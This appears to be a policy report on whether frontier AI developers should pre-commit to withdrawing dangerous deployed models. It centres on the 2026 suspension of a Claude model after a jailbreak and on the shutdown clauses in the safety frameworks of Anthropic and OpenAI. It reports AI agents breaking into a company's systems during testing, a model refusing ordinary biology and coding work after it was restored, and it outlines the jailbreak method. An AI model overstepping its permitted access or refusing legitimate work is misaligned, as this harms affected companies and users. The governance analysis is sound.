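# Committing in advance to shut down a deployed AI model that is found to be dangerous

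## What it means to withdraw a deployed model

Companies keep learning about their AI models after release. A user or outside tester may get help with a cyberattack that the company thought it had blocked, or the model may take an action nobody asked for. A company that runs the model on machines it controls can respond by withdrawing it, which means ending access to it. Some developers use the word "de-deploy" instead. A withdrawal is called a suspension if the company plans to restore the model once stated conditions are met. It is called a rollback if the company replaces the model with an earlier or less capable one so that users keep some service. The policy question is whether developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, should publicly promise to respond this way before anything goes wrong.

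### From weights to users

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, puts their number in the billions and adds that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Every request requires new computation, so a model cannot answer a question or take the next step in a task unless a machine holds the weights and runs inference. A developer that wants to stop a model can therefore either stop running inference or delete the weights, and the two options have very different consequences.

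Deployment means making a model available for use, either externally to customers or internally to the developer's own staff and systems. Outsiders see little of internal deployment. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a November 2026 post about a system for tracking and stopping such use, mentions model training, evaluation and data processing among the research jobs that run inference.

Most customers of a hosted model never hold its weights. Some use the developer's own app or website. Others write software that sends requests to the developer's programming interface (API), and many of them build products whose users may not know whose model they are using. Others buy access from a cloud company that resells the model along with its computing services. Rozenshtein notes that when a model is served over an API, the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer may not own all of these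 servers, since developers also depend on other companies for hardware. By his account, Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a supplier of its computing power. Where a cloud company resells a model, the model may run in that company's data centres, and the developer needs the company's help to stop it, but together they still control every machine involved.

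### Four acts that share one name

Journalists and legislators tend to call any way of stopping an AI system a "kill switch". The term comes from factories, where one switch stops every machine on the floor. For AI, the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality", Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Hall (2026) in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Nitzberg suggests a signal that every data-centre chip would have to receive each minute to keep working. Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product called "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), it targets the resources needed by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, using other software as they go. Because the term covers such different mechanisms, a promise to "use the kill switch" would commit a developer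 to very little until someone specified the act, and there are at least four candidates.

A developer can withdraw a model from only some users, such as an account, a company, or everyone whose requests follow a certain pattern, and can later restore their access. This works only if the developer can identify the users it wants to exclude. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality and, as Rozenshtein recounts, pulled both models for everyone within hours.

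Anthropic eventually took the more drastic step of ending its customers' access by every route. This is also reversible, because the developer keeps the weights and can reopen the service when it likes. But the developer cannot take back what users obtained before the shutdown, such as attack code that still works without the model.

Even then, the model may still be running for the developer's own staff or in its research jobs. Stopping inference everywhere means stopping those uses too, which can require separate mechanisms. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI serves its customers from relatively centralised infrastructure and already had tools for taking a model down there. Its research jobs are decentralised and change frequently, so the company placed the new stopping mechanism at the point where inference happens instead of relying on each job's code. Inference can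 resume once the developer allows it, so stopping it is also reversible.

The difference between ending access and stopping inference matters most when the danger comes from the model's own actions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to The Indian Express (2026), the agents were being tested without guardrails at the time. Closing the API to all customers would not have stopped them.

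Deleting every copy of a model's weights is the only step in a withdrawal that a developer cannot undo. The developer could train again, at great expense, but the result would be a new model. Deletion also removes something that investigators may want to examine. The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models, would also require a developer under an emergency order to preserve the weights. The word "kill" is misleading here, because a model can be permanently out of use while its weights remain intact in storage.

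### Models that nobody can recall

Cutting off users, ending access and stopping inference all require the model to run only on machines that the developer or its partners control. Many models are deliberately released to run elsewhere. Developers can keep a model's weights private, give some users limited access to them, or let anyone download them in full, which makes it an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that open-weight releases are irreversible because nobody can recall the weights.

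In August 2025, for example, OpenAI put two gpt-oss models on Hugging Face for download and also offered them through Microsoft's cloud, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). To withdraw them, Microsoft could end its hosted service, and OpenAI could ask Hugging Face to take the files down, which would make new copies harder to find. Neither step would remove copies already on other people's computers. Withdrawing a closed model would likewise leave any stolen copies of its weights in place.

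Open-weight models therefore mostly cannot be withdrawn. This exception is significant because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found, major open-weight releases since January 2025 had narrowed the capability gap with the leading closed models. Developers of open-weight models can control the risk almost entirely through the decision whether to release.

### Promising not to release, and promising to withdraw

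The companies' existing promises also began with that decision. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and the UK government emphasised that the list also included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to say how they would keep risks below them, and to publish all this in a safety framework. In the best-known passage, in the fourth paragraph of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) (quoted here from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents), the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds.

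A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of them centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training to create a known threat. The developer must then guard the model's weights against theft and put safeguards on the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or adding classifiers, which are separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs.

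METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting if the protections are not ready, but its heading refers to halting "deployment plans", meaning deployments that have not happened yet. OpenAI's text, as METR quotes it, requires adequate safeguards on models above the "High" threshold "before they are deployed". This leaves open what the company must do if it deploys a model in good faith and somebody then discovers a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

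"Deploy" could cover both releasing a model and continuing to serve it. The Seoul text gives this reading some support. Under it, companies are to assess risks across a model's whole life, and to "further develop and deploy" only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. This wider reading seems better, but nothing in the text explicitly rules out the narrow one. The commitments contain no word for withdrawing a model and set no deadline for doing so.

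A promise to withdraw a model is also harder to keep than a promise not to release one. A developer can keep the second by doing nothing, and it mainly loses revenue it had not yet earned. To withdraw a model, it has to take the model away from customers who already depend on it, which may itself cause harm. The Indian Express raises the possibility that an abrupt shutdown could disrupt power grids or financial systems. The developer is also likely to have worse evidence. Before release it can choose its tests and wait for the results, but afterwards it may learn of a danger from a stranger's report of one incident, with the facts in dispute. Nitzberg worries that people would have to decide when to use any kill switch before they had all the information.

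### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For two years after Seoul, this work was largely drafting. In the summer of 2026, the US government forced the suspension of Fable 5, and in July OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. The kill switch bill followed within days (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of human extinction, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and its co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches. On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a bill requiring kill switches about two years earlier, ordered a panel of experts to consider one for advanced AI systems. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone,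 Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

### What a promise would have to settle

Anyone drafting or judging a commitment to withdraw a model faces three practical questions. The first is how fast the developer can do it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, while a worldwide one is almost impossible. The difficulty of cutting off a hosted frontier model is somewhere between the two. Its developer and partners know where it runs, but it may run in many data centres at once, with backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage.

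The developer must also decide whether to keep the model's weights. Keeping them lets the developer study the fault and restore the model if it turns out not to be dangerous. But someone might steal the weights, or the developer might be tempted to redeploy the model too early.

A company's promise to withdraw a dangerous model can be as vague as the kill-switch proposals that Klaassen and Frazier criticize. They complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Vermeer doubts that a company would use a switch even where building one is easy, because shutting a system down disrupts operations and weakens the company's competitive position. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks the controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. If Vermeer is right about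 the incentives, the promise has to be definite enough that an outsider could tell when the company had broken it.

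## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic cut off every customer from its two newest models on the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. It did so under a government order that it objected to, so the episode is only partial evidence about Vermeer's doubt that companies would use a switch voluntarily. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

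### The release and Amazon's report

In April Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies, because it could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work under the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 went on general release, with safeguards meant to block access to its hacking abilities. A jailbreak of Fable 5 mattered more than one of an ordinary chatbot, because in the worst case it would have given the public the hacking abilities Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

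Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated the company's view that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. According to the company, its own teams, private organisations and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

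Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells the Claude models through its cloud business, AWS. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

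Amazon has disclosed very little. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that Amazon does not share the details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5, so it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative.

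### The order and the cut-off

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June before the order. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. Eastern Time call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in Newswav's *US Govt’s export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*). Amodei and his colleagues argued on the calls that the jailbreak was minor and that other models could do the same things.

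Both sides say that the government asked Anthropic to take the models down and that Anthropic kept serving them until it had a legal order. The case therefore does not support the idea that a developer would withdraw a model unprompted. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic would refuse in a real emergency, since the company did not believe it was facing one. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had complied with a smaller government request to end one foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company complied quickly.

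The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in an export-control letter whose legal basis lawyers dispute. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, warned of criminal and civil penalties. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A rule based on nationality was also poorly suited to the government's stated concern, since an American could have used the same jailbreak.

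IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's own notice, is timed at 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. IsDown's log uses UTC, so this was 8:50 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, about three and a half hours after the order. Some 36 minutes later, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", and that other models still worked. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves that notice. Axios reports that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The shutdown therefore took less than five hours from the order and about nine from the 1 p.m. call, although these times come from public notices and press reports, and the last request may have failed at a somewhat different time.

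The models stopped working in the Claude app, the programming interface, Claude Code and Claude Cowork (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic's older models remained available. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to react overnight. Notion, which makes workspace software, switched its customers' custom agents to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model (Pulsetic, *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596*, 2026). Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models, acknowledged at 8:25 a.m. UTC, eleven hours after the order, that requests to Fable 5 were failing (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026).

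A developer and its cloud partners can thus withdraw a hosted frontier model worldwide in an evening, at least when the model is a few days old and an earlier one can take over much of its work. It is less certain that they could act as quickly with a model that customers have relied on for a year.

### What the bypass produced

Most of the public detail about Amazon's technique comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring its product and protecting its reputation. In a statement on 12 June, the company wrote that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all already known. In a longer post on 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

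Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the abilities Amazon had documented remained available throughout the suspension, because Opus 4.8 was still on sale. But the comparison covers only the outputs in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how much more a skilled attacker might have done with Fable 5 using the same technique and more time. Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models is the one that most needs an independent check.

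Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. She thought Amazon's researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask, which was the model's intended use. She got the report from Anthropic, but there is no evidence that this influenced her opinion.

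The government's case has come mainly through officials' remarks. A senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. That would confirm that the jailbreak worked, which Anthropic accepts, but would not show whether it produced anything dangerous. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not learn the basis for the suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with the company.

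Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, gave the most formal account when he testified before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was based on a phone call and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and said no such review was required.

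Kessler's answer seems to conflict with Anthropic's post, in which the company writes that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports this fairly, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had found inadequate. Both could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But Kessler described the government's conclusion and not the tests behind it, so outsiders cannot infer from the order that Fable 5 was dangerous. Anthropic's own testing does not establish that the model was safe either.

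### The new classifier

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this deliberate over-blocking a safety margin. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique got requests within this margin past the classifiers, but not the dangerous requests beyond it. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 handles it instead.

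According to Anthropic, the new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist other attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging but doesn't say how many, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms.

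Officials have said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic does not state how long the classifier took to build, but the government's 90-minute deadline would hardly have been enough time to train and test one. In practice, the government was therefore demanding that Anthropic withdraw the model.

### The return

In June, officials stated inconsistent conditions for ending the suspension. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports another official saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak but could not harden the government's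 systems, and many security experts think unbreakable guardrails are impossible.

Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed "certain trusted partners" to use it again, along with those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. This order makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, since Anthropic knew the identity of every Mythos 5 customer but not of every Fable 5 customer.

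On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by them. The outlet could not establish which changes had persuaded officials. By then Anthropic had built the classifier and promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. Because so many concessions came together, the classifier may or may not have been the decisive one.

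Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July through its own products. Customers of the cloud platforms AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry regained access later, though *Fable’s Return and Fallout* says this was "soon after". Notion recorded its own outage as lasting 18 days and 19 hours.

### What the outage cost

The best-documented complaint came from Legion, a US company that makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion told the court that it had instantly lost a tool central to its development work and called the harm "immediate" and "irreparable". As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to describe its losses in strong terms, and Opus 4.8 was still available. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies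 and researchers had been using Fable 5, but he mentioned no specific harm in the remarks Nolan reports.

*Total Recall*, by the research company Forrester, argues that the suspension probably did little damage to businesses because most were still testing the model and had not yet built it into products. The suspension is therefore a poor guide to the damage that withdrawing an established model would do. It also suggests that a developer who doubts a new release does less harm by withdrawing it in the first days than by waiting.

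Individual subscribers had smaller losses. Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, according to a Forbes report cited by Tech Jack Solutions (2026). When Fable 5 returned, subscribers got fewer included days than originally promised (TweakTown, *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*), although Anthropic later extended the period to 12 July. Some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and more coding work.

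Anthropic's own losses are harder to determine, and its two posts contain no estimate of lost revenue. The company was preparing to list its shares after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and it would plainly have to tell investors about an order that could switch off its best product at a few hours' notice. After the ban, while the models were still offline, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. Abroad, the ban damaged customers' confidence in American suppliers. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

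## What developers have promised and what they did when tested

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once explicitly promised to take a model out of use if its protections fell short. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, less than four months before the government's order. The framework therefore did not oblige the company to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's frameworks deal mainly with what must happen before a release. When its models caused trouble that summer, OpenAI paused some training and cancelled a release, but neither step took a product away from customers.

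### The clause Anthropic had in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. It set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research, and specified the protections a model would need at each one. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. ASL-3 had separate standards for misuse by users and theft of the model's weights.

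These rules could apply to a model already on sale, because Anthropic promised to screen existing models as well as new ones. It would test a model fully if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, or if the model was far enough ahead of the last one it had fully tested. If the company could not show that the model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. This is a strength of the policy, because the rules could apply before anyone had proved the model dangerous.

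Under Section 6.2, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the full standard, such as blocking some responses, using a weaker model for one subject area, or making its automated monitoring more sensitive. If these measures could not give that assurance, Anthropic would "de-deploy the model" and roll back to one below the threshold. It could lift the suspension once the original model met the standard.

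Anthropic would "delete model weights" only if it could not protect them well enough against theft, even with interim measures. A jailbreak alone would not have triggered deletion, because it defeats the safeguards against misuse but does not let anyone steal the weights.

This promise is much more definite than anything in the Seoul commitments, but it still left Anthropic a lot of discretion. Anthropic promised to act "promptly" but set no deadline. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether interim measures were good enough. They had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy, but did not need approval from either. The same two people settled any unintended ambiguity in the wording. A footnote added that Anthropic would choose, from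 the measures that met the safety criteria, those that changed customers' experience least. Anthropic wrote that withdrawing a model "should rarely be necessary".

It is also debatable whether section 6.2 covered a jailbreak found after release. The wording best fits the discovery that a model is more capable than its developer thought, and fits less well when somebody gets past the ASL-3 safeguards a model already has. The second case was becoming the more important one. According to *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's assessment of companies' safety practices, Anthropic had deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3.

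Two other passages help fill the gap. Anthropic had to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, and would restrict deployment if it could not show that they met the standard. It also promised to write and rehearse procedures for severe jailbreaks, "including restricting access in safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated". I read these passages, together with section 6.2, as a promise to withdraw a model whose safeguards had failed beyond repair. But a company that wanted to keep the model on sale could argue that it had promised only to re-approve its safeguards every year and to have a procedure ready.

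The clause had a larger gap on hacking. Version 2.2 named cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards, but it set no threshold and required no particular protections. If the clause had still been in force in June 2026, the bypass that Amazon reported would not automatically have triggered it, because the bypass concerned finding and exploiting software flaws.

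### What took its place

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy for *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version has no equivalent of the earlier sentences about de-deploying a model and deleting its weights. Anthropic argued that if one developer held back alone, less careful rivals might set the pace. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

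The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally." For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, it plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. It expects these protections to be good enough but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt. It doesn't state what it will do with a model on sale if the protections prove inadequate, which is the situation section 6.2 had addressed.

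Version 3 relies mainly on Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In each report, the company describes its models' dangerous abilities, its protections and the remaining risk, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on any resulting deployment plans. Anthropic would have breached version 2.2 if it kept serving a model that needed ASL-3 protections and had nothing equivalent, but version 3 allows it to keep serving the model and explain why.

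Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Under the policy, it should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. A company that weakened an individual safeguard and disclosed this in its next report could reasonably claim to have followed the policy.

Version 3.0 contains two firm commitments to delay "AI development and deployment", but both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. The company will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such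 a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until it at least matches their precautions.

"Highly capable" is a very high bar. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, a model meets it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. A model could help a novice make a biological weapon and still fall far short of both conditions. The word "delay" also fits a deployment that has not happened yet. It could be read broadly enough to cover a suspension, but Anthropic used a clear verb for suspension in 2025 and no longer does.

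In April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.1, partly because readers had found some of the language unclear. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, as it had been under version 3.0. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even outside the listed scenarios. This is the closest the July text comes to the old clause. It is useful because nobody inside the company can claim the policy forbids a pause. But a developer can stop selling its own product without a policy, and an outsider could hardly ever show that Anthropic had failed to consider stopping.

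The reporting schedule is also a problem. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Finding a serious weakness in a model already on sale doesn't trigger one. The policy would let Anthropic wait months before addressing such a weakness in a report, although it could publish sooner.

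In some respects version 3 is stronger. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Version 2.2 also made an exception for this situation, in a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Since April the Trust has been able to request an external review, and at least 200 employees now receive each report unredacted. People inside and outside the company will probably know more about the risks than they did in 2025, but they no longer have a sentence they could cite against the company if it knew of a risk and carried on.

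The Fable 5 episode does not seem to have changed this part of the policy. Version 3.4 took effect a week after the model returned. Anthropic lists five changes, to the definition of automated research and to the scope, circulation, redaction and external review of Risk Reports. None deals with a jailbreak found after release, and the policy's table of thresholds still has no entry for cyberattacks.

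Anthropic's plans for such an event may be in another document. Shortly before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence and the company's response to safety incidents. It described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy and the new document as its means of complying with the law. Anthropic may therefore still have a procedure for withdrawing a model, but the de-deployment clause is no longer in the policy where the company sets out what it believes best practice should be.

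### How Anthropic treated its earlier rules

As far as is known, Anthropic has never had to carry out section 6.2 in public, but its handling of two smaller rules gives some idea of how a company behaves when its policy becomes inconvenient.

The first version of the policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent round three days late, which it said had allowed better tests. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that some had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had encouraged rushed work.

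A three-day delay is trivial, and the longer interval may well have been the better rule, but the episode is still useful to anyone drafting a commitment. Because the policy had a number in it, Anthropic could see that it had missed the deadline and felt obliged to tell the public. A policy that said only "promptly" would not have led to such an admission. The episode also shows that a company can change a deadline it finds awkward.

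The other case concerned a threshold in version 2.2. If a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

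This can be read as caution, since Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. But version 2.2 also required the company to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show otherwise. When that judgement is subjective, a developer has plenty of room to conclude that it has shown the model is below the threshold, and the pressure to do so would be far greater if the alternative were to withdraw a popular product. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

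### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has a voluntary framework and another written to satisfy regulators. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. For each area it sets a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI will not deploy a model above High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, the company must have safeguards even during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

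None of the responses attached to these thresholds requires OpenAI to withdraw a model it is already serving. As with the Seoul commitments, that duty exists only if "deploy" includes continuing to serve a model, and a company under commercial pressure is unlikely to read the word that way.

OpenAI's earlier beta framework was more helpful on this point, perhaps by accident. It rated each model's risk after safeguards, and "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". If a model's score rose above "medium" after release, for instance because somebody found a jailbreak, then on a natural reading OpenAI would no longer have been allowed to deploy it. The 2025 text replaced this rule with a requirement that models have safeguards in place "before they are deployed", which ties the rule more closely to release.

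OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines the framework's text with a method that distinguishes what a document demands from what it encourages or allows. OpenAI often writes "require", but it is fair to doubt that a requirement guarantees anything if executives can overrule the people who judge whether it has been met.

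OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed on 28 May 2026. It describes how the company meets Californian and European rules, and it sets a much lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

This newer document comes closer to dealing with models in use. OpenAI may assess a model's risks after deployment as well as before. It must record why it considers the risks acceptable, including any reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds enough protection. The company must also keep monitoring the model after launch, partly to see whether it needs more protection. Together, these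 passages almost amount to a withdrawal clause, but they do not commit OpenAI to taking the model down if one of the recorded conditions occurs.

OpenAI's published incident procedures do not specify when it would shut down a model. Under these procedures, response teams investigate and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents", which could mean withdrawing a model for everyone or blocking one account. The detailed steps are in a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which may go further. OpenAI does treat being unable to reliably shut down a model as a systemic risk, since the framework includes it in the definition of "loss of control".

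### The other large developers

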